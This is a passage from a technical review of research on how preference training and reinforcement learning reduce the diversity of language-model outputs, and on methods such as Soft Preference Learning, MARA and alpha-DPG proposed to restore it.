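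After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model raised its first-attempt success rate from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval, the programming test that Chen and colleagues introduced with Codex. Its average embedding distance on that test was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41. Among correct programs only, the distance was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model. This comparison is rough because the base model solved few problems more than once, but it suggests that correct programs can become less diverse even when the overall average is stable.

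The stories are a real example of the birthday-present problem. Think's stories scored higher than the base model's for varied wording (0.80 against 0.23), but lower on embedding distance (0.20 against 0.54) and Vendi score (2.6 against 6.9). The judge preferred Think's stories 97% of the time. The change would probably please someone reading a single story, but not someone who wanted sixteen different plots.

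Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning step itself makes answers more alike. They forced the Think models to answer without reasoning and reported that diversity did not recover on any task. Their detailed results support that for most tasks, but not for summarisation. Embedding distance for summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose on both sets of news articles. But the summaries also got much worse. For Reddit posts, their win rate against human-written references fell from 38% to 13%, so some of the extra variety probably came from bad writing.

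### How much of the loss is wrong answers?

Defenders of alignment argue that much of the measured loss of diversity is a loss of wrong answers. For example, a base model that gives eight different answers to a sum is more diverse than one that always gives the right answer, but the seven wrong answers have no value. Karouzos and colleagues tested this argument on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring the embedding distance between outputs twice, once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones. If alignment removed only errors, the distance between correct outputs would not change.

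The table uses their averages for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The last column shows the drop among correct outputs divided by the drop among all outputs.

| Task | All outputs | Correct outputs | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions about format) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
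| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares of the diversity loss that removing errors does not explain: 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for the maths tasks and under 10% for HumanEval. The two sets of figures differ most on MBPP, where they report 38%. In both sets, removing errors explains nearly all of the loss on HumanEval, a programming test, and very little of it on IFEval, which tests instructions about format.

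Even among correct answers, some of the lost diversity may be harmless. A base model can reach the right number and then ramble, which increases the embedding distance between its answers. The two models are also compared on partly different problems, because a problem counts for a model only if that model solves it at least twice.

Repeated sampling gives a more practical test of diversity. If a model's attempts fail in different ways, taking the most common of 16 answers should correct many of its mistakes. On GSM8K, voting this way raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. Two models that both got about 49% of algebra problems right on the first attempt allow a fairer comparison. Voting raised the accuracy of the RL-Zero model trained on maths by 15 points and that of Think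 without its reasoning by 7. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were also about twice as far apart.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces "effective semantic diversity", which counts only outputs that meet a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, were often less diverse by ordinary measures, but they were more diverse than base and SFT models by the new measure.

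The two studies can both be right. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, all different, and 5 work. A tuned model writes 100 programs, of which 90 work, using 12 different methods. Any two working programs from the tuned model are more likely to be alike, but the tuned model still produces 12 working methods to the base model's 5. Shypula and colleagues' measure is more useful when the number of samples is fixed and fairly small. After thousands of samples, the base model may find methods that the tuned model has stopped producing, as in the pass@k curves that cross.

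### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks have no single right answer, so a loss of variety on them can't be excused as quality control. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four aligned versions. These were Meta's Llama-Instruct and three successive stages of Tülu 3, an open training recipe that uses supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning.

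In one experiment, each model was asked 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models slightly preferred 7 but were otherwise fairly even. The aligned models strongly preferred 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the aligned models spread their choices more evenly, but usually by never repeating a number. Only about 0.15% of truly random ten-number sequences from this range have no repeats. About three repeats is typical, and three was also the most common number of repeats in the base models' sequences.

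Predictability is a disadvantage in a game. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek against a program that read their move probabilities and always countered the most likely move. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| | Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses | Hide-and-seek, wins |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 86% |
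| Base model | −15.0 | 75.5% |
| Tülu, after supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 53.1% |
| Tülu, after DPO | −34.0 | 34.9% |
| Tülu, complete | −33.6 | 33.2% |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | 31.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for some of the lost diversity here and DPO for much of the rest, which looks more like Olmo's Instruct line than its Think line. The aligned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do, while the base models showed no such consistent pattern.

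These tests are weak evidence about discovery. A model that needs a random number can run a line of code, and choosing evenly among three known moves is a different skill from inventing a new one. The poetry test is more relevant. In a contest with human judges, the base models wrote the most original poems in every comparison, while the aligned models seemed to trade originality for pleasantness. The contest was small, so it is better evidence that a model's poems can become more pleasant and less original than of how large the difference is.

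### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that asking several aligned models is a poor way to recover the variety each one has lost, because the models converge on similar ideas. They tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, and report 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times.

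When one model answered the same request several times, the average embedding similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between answers from different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about success and wealth. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers described time as a river, and a smaller group were about a weaver.

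Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues had reported, only as a guide to the scale, that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Most such pairs answer different requests, so they should have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8.

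The effect is smaller after this criticism, but it remains. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8, two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found many metaphors for time besides a river and a weaver, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. But 80% of their 750 answers used the river, as did 90% of the answers they re-examined from the original study. Rewording the request reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the effective number of ideas.

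People also say that time is a river, so a fair test needs human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that language models had written most of them. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares human answers in 13 languages with the outputs of 23 models. In every language and by every similarity measure, a model's answers were more alike than the human ones. This comparison favours the humans because it uses repeated answers from each model but single answers from many people. One person asked the same question fifty times might be repetitive too. The study also had only about 90 human answers per language.

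Qiu and colleagues found that the amount of sameness depends heavily on what you measure. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 requests and applied 25 measures. For each measure they compared the average distance between answers from the same model, from different models and from random pairs, using

(random − between models) / (random − within a model).

A result of 1 means two models' answers differ no more than two answers from a single model, and 0 means they differ as much as random pairs.

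| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Style of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |

So the models tend to say similar things in different words. The 0.91 probably overstates how similar the content is, because random pairs mostly answer different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues criticised this kind of comparison.

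Qiu and colleagues also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. Embedding distance between models fell by 10%, while distance in sentence-level content rose by 10%, so a study that used only embeddings would have reported convergence. The models' sizes and designs also changed, so we can't attribute either trend to alignment.

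The comparison of training stages is more relevant to alignment, though it covers only two recipes, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The average embedding distance between the two recipes' models fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Their answers also became more similar in wording and in sentence-by-sentence content. Preference training therefore seems to have made these two models' answers more alike, although their openings, closings and use of headings became more different.

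### Stories compared with human stories

Fiction is one area with good human comparisons. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where people post short stories. They kept pairs of human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer was likely to have copied the other, and had ten models write two stories for each prompt.

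They then showed annotators one story and asked which of two others had the more similar narrative. This is easier to judge than creativity, and the two annotators assigned to each set agreed 86% of the time. When the first story came from a model, annotators judged a different model's story to be more similar than a human one in 91% of judgements.

One hundred human-annotated sets of stories were too few to compare particular models, so Thennal D K and Hatzel used an automatic method on 53,240 more. It compared embeddings of each story's themes, events and outcomes to pick which of two options was more similar to a starting story, and its choices matched the annotators' 82% of the time. When the same model wrote the starting story and one of the options, the method picked that option 74% of the time for Kimi K2.5 and between about 80% and 90% of the time for nearly all the other large models.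 When the starting story was human, the method picked a second human story over a model's only 31% of the time.

That last figure means that a human story is usually closer to a model's story than to another human's, which may seem odd. But this would happen if human stories were spread evenly around a circle, with every model story at the centre. A second human story would then be closer to the first than the centre is only if it lay within 60 degrees on either side, which would happen a third of the time. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret their results in much the same way. They think the strongest models write a kind of average story that resembles many human stories but lacks the differences between them.

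A separate test with GPT-5 as the judge supports this. In its most confident judgements, GPT-5 matched two human stories 7% of the time when the alternatives came from the strongest models, and 50% of the time when they came from small Olmo models. The small models' stories were still similar to each other, but they were not near the centre of the human ones.

We can't tell from the study how much diversity alignment removed, because the researchers excluded the Olmo base model for writing incoherent stories. Among the later small Olmo checkpoints, the supervised fine-tuned model repeated itself least and was the only one that responded much to temperature. Its own second story was the closer match 99% of the time at temperature 0.2 and 77% of the time at 1.0, while the models trained on preferences hardly changed. Showing models all the earlier stories and asking for something as different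 as possible reduced repetition, but their stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled human ones.

Karouzos and colleagues cite experiments in which co-writing with an aligned model made people's texts more alike and brainstorming with ChatGPT gave different users more similar ideas. These experiments measure the variety of a group's work, which depends on the suggestions people accept and how they edit them. A model with very diverse outputs could still make a group's work more uniform if everyone kept the same kind of suggestion.

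## Does the training objective itself cause the loss of diversity?

The training objective causes some of the loss, but not all, because models also lose diversity in supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward to maximise. Some researchers blame the objective's KL penalty for the collapse, while others say it keeps outputs varied. Much of this disagreement comes from what they compare the trained model with. A model trained with the penalty is usually more varied than one trained without it, but it can still be much less varied than its reference, or than the people whose preferences it learned.

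### What happens without the penalty

Wang, Shen and colleagues (*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, 2025) treated planning as route-finding. They built a random network of 100 points joined by one-way links and trained a one-layer transformer to write a valid route between two given points. They first trained the model to imitate random routes, then trained it with policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise.

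Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, but its diversity kept falling. By the end, it wrote only one route for each pair, although every valid route earned the same reward. Its accuracy on new pairs also fell as it lost diversity.

Chance alone can cause a loss of diversity. Suppose two valid routes each have a probability of 50%. Whichever one the model samples earns a reward, which raises its probability slightly, say to 52%. These random changes add up, and a route whose probability falls close to zero is rarely sampled again. Wang and colleagues prove that once the model has stopped making mistakes, further updates never bring it closer, on average, to an even split between the valid steps.

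With the penalty, training converges to a model in which each step's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(p/β), where p is the chance that the step belongs to a valid route. This stops rare valid steps from disappearing, but it also limits how much a weak model can improve. Suppose one step always leads to a valid route and the alternatives never do. With β at 0.5, training raises that step's probability from 50% to 88%, but from 1% to only 7%. In the experiments, a larger β gave more varied routes and lower training accuracy.

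The same trade-off appears in a much larger model. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean and tested it on 200 theorems. GRPO without a KL penalty raised the success rate on a single attempt from 55.3% to 70.0%, but pass@256 fell from 86.5% to 81.0%. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the single-attempt rate reached only 60.7%, but pass@256 stayed at 87.0%. *PrAg-PO* (2026) similarly reports that a β of 0.04 delayed the collapse of a GRPO run but left its accuracy substantially lower.

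Other experiments, however, suggest that the penalty doesn't always preserve diversity in practice. Kirk and colleagues found that raising β made summaries less diverse, and Yue and colleagues found that a very weak penalty lowered pass@128. Lee and colleagues describe several methods that weaken or remove the penalty and can widen the range of problems a model solves, though they often make training unstable.

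However, the collapse also happens without the KL penalty, so it makes little sense to blame the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by how often the policy produces that outcome. If two answers both earn a reward of 1 and the policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, their adjusted rewards are about 1.1 and 10, so training favours the rarer answer until both are equally likely.

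### Why the best policy can be narrow

Even if the penalty opposes collapse, it may be too weak to prevent it. GX-Chen and colleagues investigated this by examining the best policy under the objective, leaving aside the difficulties of reaching it. They call a policy's distribution multimodal if it gives all high-reward outputs a high probability. At commonly used settings, the best policy is often not multimodal.

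One reason is that, when β is small, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 produced odds of about 10^43 to 1. For the higher-scoring output to be no more than ten times as likely, the two rewards would have to be within 0.0023 of each other. Reward models fitted to human judgements are nowhere near that precise, so a meaningless difference in score can eliminate a good answer.

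When responses have equal rewards, the best policy keeps them in the same proportions as the reference does, for any β and either direction of the KL penalty, so equal rewards don't solve the problem.

Switching from reverse to forward KL preserves less diversity than the label "mass-covering" suggests. With a forward KL penalty and β at 0.001, the best policy gives the same two outputs, which have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and equal probability under the reference, probabilities of 99.5% and 0.5%. That is far less extreme than the ratio of 10^43 to 1 under reverse KL, but ten samples would still usually contain only the first output.

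GX-Chen and colleagues then asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They trained it with several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred.

The optimal policy under the training objective can't fully explain that result. Both numbers earned the same reward, so that policy would have kept the starting model's odds between them. A run that ended with only 2s even reversed those odds, since the starting model favored the other number. Some of the collapse must therefore have come from the training process.

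### A 60–40 split among raters

The narrowness of the best policy matters most for preference training, since people rarely agree completely. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), which is log 1.5, or 0.405. If the reference gives the two answers equally often, the best policy favours A by odds of

exp(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β) to 1.

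| β | Odds in favour of A | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 3,300 to 1 | 99.97% |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10^17 to 1 | practically 100% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result and note that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1 in RLHF and DPO. At these values, a preference held by a modest majority of raters becomes nearly unanimous in the model's outputs.

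The contradiction in the literature is clearest when the vote is even closer. If 51% of raters prefer A, a model trained to maximise reward without a penalty produces A every time. With a KL penalty and β at 0.1, it produces A 60% of the time. The penalty preserves most of the diversity that pure reward maximisation would destroy, but it still lets training exaggerate the majority's share from 51% to 60%.

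Losing diversity can also hurt problem-solving. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. At β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes the training objective uses coordinates in 1.7% of attempts, so it has a 24% chance of using them at least once in 16 attempts. A policy that kept the 60–40 split would almost certainly do so.

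Whether the exaggeration is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If B is worse and 40% of raters missed its mistake, we want a model that nearly always gives A. Slocum and colleagues similarly point out that a policy that favours the majority averages out random errors, much as a vote would. But if A and B suit different people, or are two equally good ways to write a sentence, the same policy removes valuable variety. A Bradley-Terry reward can't distinguish these cases, because it is fitted only to the 60–40 split.

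### When the reference overrules the raters

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for a model that practically ignores a minority's preferences. They show that the best policy reproduces the reward model's preferences when β is 1 and the reference gives all valid responses the same probability, which no real language model does.

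The reference can even suppress the majority's choice. Suppose it suggests tea 99 times as often as coffee, while 60% of raters prefer coffee. The best policy suggests coffee only 1.5% of the time with β at 1, 37% with β at 0.1, and 97% with β at 0.05. A β of about 0.08 would match the raters' 60%, but a question with different starting odds would need a different β. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing KL with another f-divergence, the broad family of measures that includes KL, doesn't remove the bias.

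In their experiments with Llama 2 and a smaller model, the reference usually assigned one of two sampled responses a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model was more evenly balanced. They suspect that length explains part of this, since every extra token lowers a text's probability. The finding is less alarming than it sounds because many texts can express the same opinion, so a model may be far more likely to produce one exact text than another without being much more likely to express its opinion.

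To fix this, they drop the reference and reward entropy instead, so that each response's probability is proportional to exp(reward). Used alone, this method causes numerical problems and unnatural text, so they apply it only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference and keep the KL penalty for the others. With β at 1, the mismatch between Llama 2's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 nats.

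The method brought the model closer to the reward model's preferences but did not make its outputs more diverse, as measured by entropy. With β at 0.1, the version with the lowest mismatch had an entropy of 0.90, against 0.92 for ordinary RLHF. Its answers were also longer, averaging 256 tokens against 131.

### Separating the two parts of the penalty

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference but change its weight in the training objective. The KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus the policy's entropy. The cross-entropy is the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's outputs, so it is large when those outputs are unlikely under the reference. Ordinary training gives both terms the weight β, so lowering β to let the policy move further from the reference also weakens the incentive for variety.

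Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight. With γ for that weight, the objective is

average reward + γ · entropy − β · cross-entropy.

Written out in terms of the policy's outputs, this is the average of

r(y) − γ · log π(y) + β · log π_ref(y).

Dividing by −γ and then following the same steps as for the ordinary penalty gives the best policy:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/γ) · exp( r(y)/γ ) / Z.

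Setting γ equal to β gives the usual formula. Raising γ above β weakens the influence of both the reward and the reference. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.2, the 60–40 split becomes 88–12 instead of 98–2. With γ at 1, the raters' odds stay the same and the reference's 99-to-1 lead for tea shrinks to 1.6 to 1, so the model suggests coffee 49% of the time.

The formula also changes the relative probability of two equally rewarded solutions. If the reference writes one proof a million times as often as another, doubling γ relative to β reduces that ratio to a thousand to one.

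The same flattening also makes bad outputs more likely. With a 0-or-1 reward and both weights at 0.1, a correct answer's probability grows by a factor of about 22,000 relative to a wrong one. Raising γ to 0.2 reduces that factor to 148 and gives less weight to the higher probability the reference assigns to sensible text.

The best policy under this method is the ordinary best policy with a temperature of γ/β applied to whole texts. The usual temperature setting instead flattens the probabilities at every token. If this raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.1% to 1% at each position, the chance of at least one in a 200-token answer rises from 18% to 87%. Flattening the probabilities of whole texts preserves their ranking, so the best answers remain the most likely.

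Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on chat preferences with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning. When asked for stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept using the same name. Its stories became more varied at a token temperature of 1.4 but contained strings of nonsense, which Soft Preference Learning mostly avoided. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than adjusting token temperature on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, and it beat every sampling method they tried on six.

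Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% at 128 attempts on school maths problems that a similar model needed more than 64 attempts to solve. It beat DPO with a higher token temperature by 4%, and needed 84 attempts to match standard DPO's result at 128. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, because trying a less promising method wastes an attempt when the usual one works. Quality began to suffer before γ reached 1, the value at which the model would in theory reproduce the raters' split exactly, so the best settings were well short of it.

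### Paying more for uncommon answers

GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), uses the break-even formula to cancel the reference's preference among good answers. For each batch of sampled outputs, the algorithm

1. sets a threshold for a good answer, such as "correct" or a high percentile of the batch's scores;
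2. picks as its anchor z the good answer that the reference considers most likely;
3. replaces the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) );
4. leaves the other rewards as they are, and trains as usual.

A good answer that is a thousand times less likely than the anchor gets a bonus of 6.9β, which exactly offsets its lower probability. The best policy therefore gives every answer above the threshold the same probability.

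In the task with 1 and 2, the model learned to give both numbers about equally often in many MARA runs. For a more realistic test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests and scored its answers with a reward model not used in training. They modified RLOO, an algorithm that resembles GRPO but compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers.

| | Reward | Variety of wording | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
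|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved quality and the variety of wording, but it recovered none of the lost embedding distance. The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so only the forward KL version is clearly ahead of RLOO on those two measures.

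They also tried MARA on the design of drug molecules, where evaluating each molecule can require a simulation that takes a lot of computation. On one task with a strict quality threshold, MARA needed about 11% fewer evaluations than the standard method to find high-scoring molecules. The number of broadly different structures did not rise. MARA makes individual outputs equally likely, and it counts a thousand minor variants of one structure as a thousand outputs. It would also count each wording of the same proof as a separate output.

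MARA has a more serious drawback when the reward is unreliable. A KL penalty makes it harder for a rare output with a mistakenly high score to dominate the policy. MARA removes that protection for outputs that score above the threshold, and it gives rarer mistakes larger bonuses. It therefore suits a proof checker much better than a reward model fitted to human preferences. It also can't help with an answer the policy never samples, since only sampled answers receive a bonus.

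### Keeping correct answers in their original proportions

Kruszewski and colleagues' ideal model removes the starting model's wrong outputs and rescales the rest, keeping their relative proportions. If the starting model is wrong 60% of the time, gives a familiar proof 30% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, the target is 75% familiar and 25% unusual. For a 0-or-1 reward, the best policy under a KL penalty approaches this target as the penalty's weight, β, shrinks. They conclude that the target is sound and that diversity disappears because of how training approximates it.

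*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how the training objective could cause a loss of diversity. A neural network may be unable to match the target exactly, so training has to select among imperfect policies. Suppose a broad policy is correct 99% of the time and has a divergence of 2 nats from the reference, while a narrow one is always correct and has a divergence of 7 nats. The objective is the share of correct answers minus β times the divergence. With β at 0.01, the broad policy scores 0.97 and the narrow one 0.93. With β at 0.001, the scores are 0.988 and 0.993, so the objective favors the narrow policy even though it is only one percentage point more accurate.

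Kruszewski and colleagues therefore train towards the filtered target directly, with a method called α-DPG. For each sampled answer, it compares the target's probability with the policy's current one and sets the reward to

( target probability / policy probability )^(1 − α) − 1,

with an upper limit to keep training stable. A wrong answer has a target probability of zero, so it always gets −1. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the method cares about neglected answers. If the policy gives a correct answer a sixteenth as often as the target does, the answer earns 7 with α at 0.25, but only 0.003 with α at 0.999. Near 1, all correct answers earn almost the same, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

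These are the results on the 200 Lean theorems.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO, extra reward for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Across methods, higher accuracy on a single attempt mostly comes with lower coverage over many attempts. α-DPG with α at 0.25 has the highest coverage, but it leads the starting model by only four theorems. It proves seven that the starting model doesn't and misses three that the starting model proves, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. An older method that favours unlikely proofs does about as well as α-DPG with α at 0.9. Kruszewski and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of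 task.

They also measured how widely the models drew on previously proved theorems. Models whose proofs used a greater variety of these theorems generally had higher coverage and lower accuracy on a single attempt. This suggests that the extra coverage came at least partly from different proofs rather than different wording.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a flexible enough model can fit its target under either direction of KL, so they would object to the diagnosis. The Lean results don't resolve the disagreement. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that α could matter because it changes which policy is best among those the network can represent, or because it changes the path training takes.

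*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes a simpler change that applies the KL penalty only among correct answers. Suppose the reference solves a problem 1% of the time. A policy that always solves it and keeps the correct solutions in their original proportions is 4.6 nats from the reference under the ordinary penalty. Under the new one, its divergence is zero, so the policy isn't penalized for eliminating mistakes. In the paper's mathematics experiments, this allowed higher accuracy than an ordinary penalty of similar strength while preserving diversity among correct answers. Some accuracy was still lost, because changing one answer's probability in a neural network also changes others.

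Distribution matching can also work within a single batch. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) adds a term to GRPO that pushes the policy's relative probabilities for the sampled answers towards proportions set by their rewards, so equally good answers get equal targets. On optimisation problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal, the average quality score rose from 40.1% to 43.9%. The targets cover only the answers in the batch, so the method has the same limitation as MARA.

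### Correct answers that training forgets

The objective gave no incentive to abandon 1 in the runs that ended with only 2s. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) shows how GRPO can lose a good answer in this way. The paper simulates a policy with 300 possible responses, including two kinds of correct answer that earn the same reward. Even when the two kinds started out equally likely, random sampling made their probabilities diverge, generally faster with smaller groups.

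They then ran 900 simulations, some with uneven starting odds, using groups of 8 to 32 samples and a β of 0.01 or 0.05. In 92% of them, one kind of correct answer soon became so rare that groups averaged less than one example of it. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates. The best policy would have kept the two kinds in their original proportions, so the loss of diversity here came from learning from too few samples.

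Their remedy is to draw 128 solutions to each problem from the starting model and store a varied selection of the correct ones. During training, the policy imitates a stored solution only if that solution has become less likely than it was at the start. On six mathematics benchmarks, a model with half a billion parameters averaged 46.9% with eight attempts per problem, compared with 45.4% for GRPO and 44.2% before training. Accuracy on a single attempt was almost the same as GRPO's. Because the stored solutions all come from the starting model, replaying them can preserve that model's range but can't directly supply a solution that wasn't among the 128 samples.

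## How much of the loss comes from raters and training data?

A better objective can't correct a bias in the data. If raters mark down unusual answers, a reward model that reproduces their judgements perfectly will mark them down too, and the policy trained on it will learn to produce fewer of them. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar limit, because a model that imitates its examples perfectly is only as varied as they are.

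### Raters favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the loss of diversity to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer text that reads like other text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they judge easily read statements to be truer. Zhang and colleagues model the effect by splitting the reward in two:

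r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y).

Here r_true is the real usefulness of an answer and α is the strength of the bias. The base model serves as the reference, and its probabilities stand in for typicality because it learned to predict ordinary text. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y)/β ) / Z.

Without the bias, the exponent is 1, as in the usual formula. With α equal to β, the exponent is 2, so if the reference produces one joke four times as often as another that is just as funny, the best policy produces it sixteen times as often. Its share of the two rises from 80% to 94%. A smaller β makes the policy favor the more typical of two equally good answers even more strongly.

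To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher average log probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one in 54–62% of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of those datasets, so the bias isn't confined to human raters.

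The 0.57 estimate uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole text. For a 200-token answer with β at 0.1, the matching exponent is only about 1.03. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, which greatly overstates the sharpening by turning a 9-to-1 lead into one of about 2.5 million to 1. The bias can still matter, because at this β a reward lead large enough to win 59% of comparisons multiplies an answer's odds by more than 30, on top of any lead it already had.

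Correctness is also only part of quality. A clear, well-organised answer is probably both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one, so some of α may reflect good judgement by the raters.

Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of how much of the loss preference data could explain. Zhang and colleagues used average embedding distance to measure the variety of poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4%, the supervised fine-tuned model 20.8% and the DPO model 10.8%. Preference training roughly halved the remaining variety, but 71% of the total loss occurred earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Typicality bias in the preference pairs can't explain that earlier loss, though the example answers used for fine-tuning may carry a similar bias if people or models chose them for quality.

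Imitation does not always narrow a model, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that models can be more or less varied than their target data, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to the target in both cases. Narrow examples, such as those used to train Olmo 3's Think model, are therefore a more plausible cause of the loss than imitation itself.

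### Do raters penalise new ideas?

There is little direct evidence on whether raters dislike new ideas, as distinct from preferring familiar wording. In the poetry contest that West and Potts ran, the judges' preferences were almost unrelated to originality (a rank correlation of −0.08) and moderately correlated with pleasantness (0.34). The base model's poems were the most original, but they had the lowest median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15, and never won for pleasantness. The judges seem to have been nearly indifferent to originality, but training on such preferences could still reduce it in favor of qualities they did reward.

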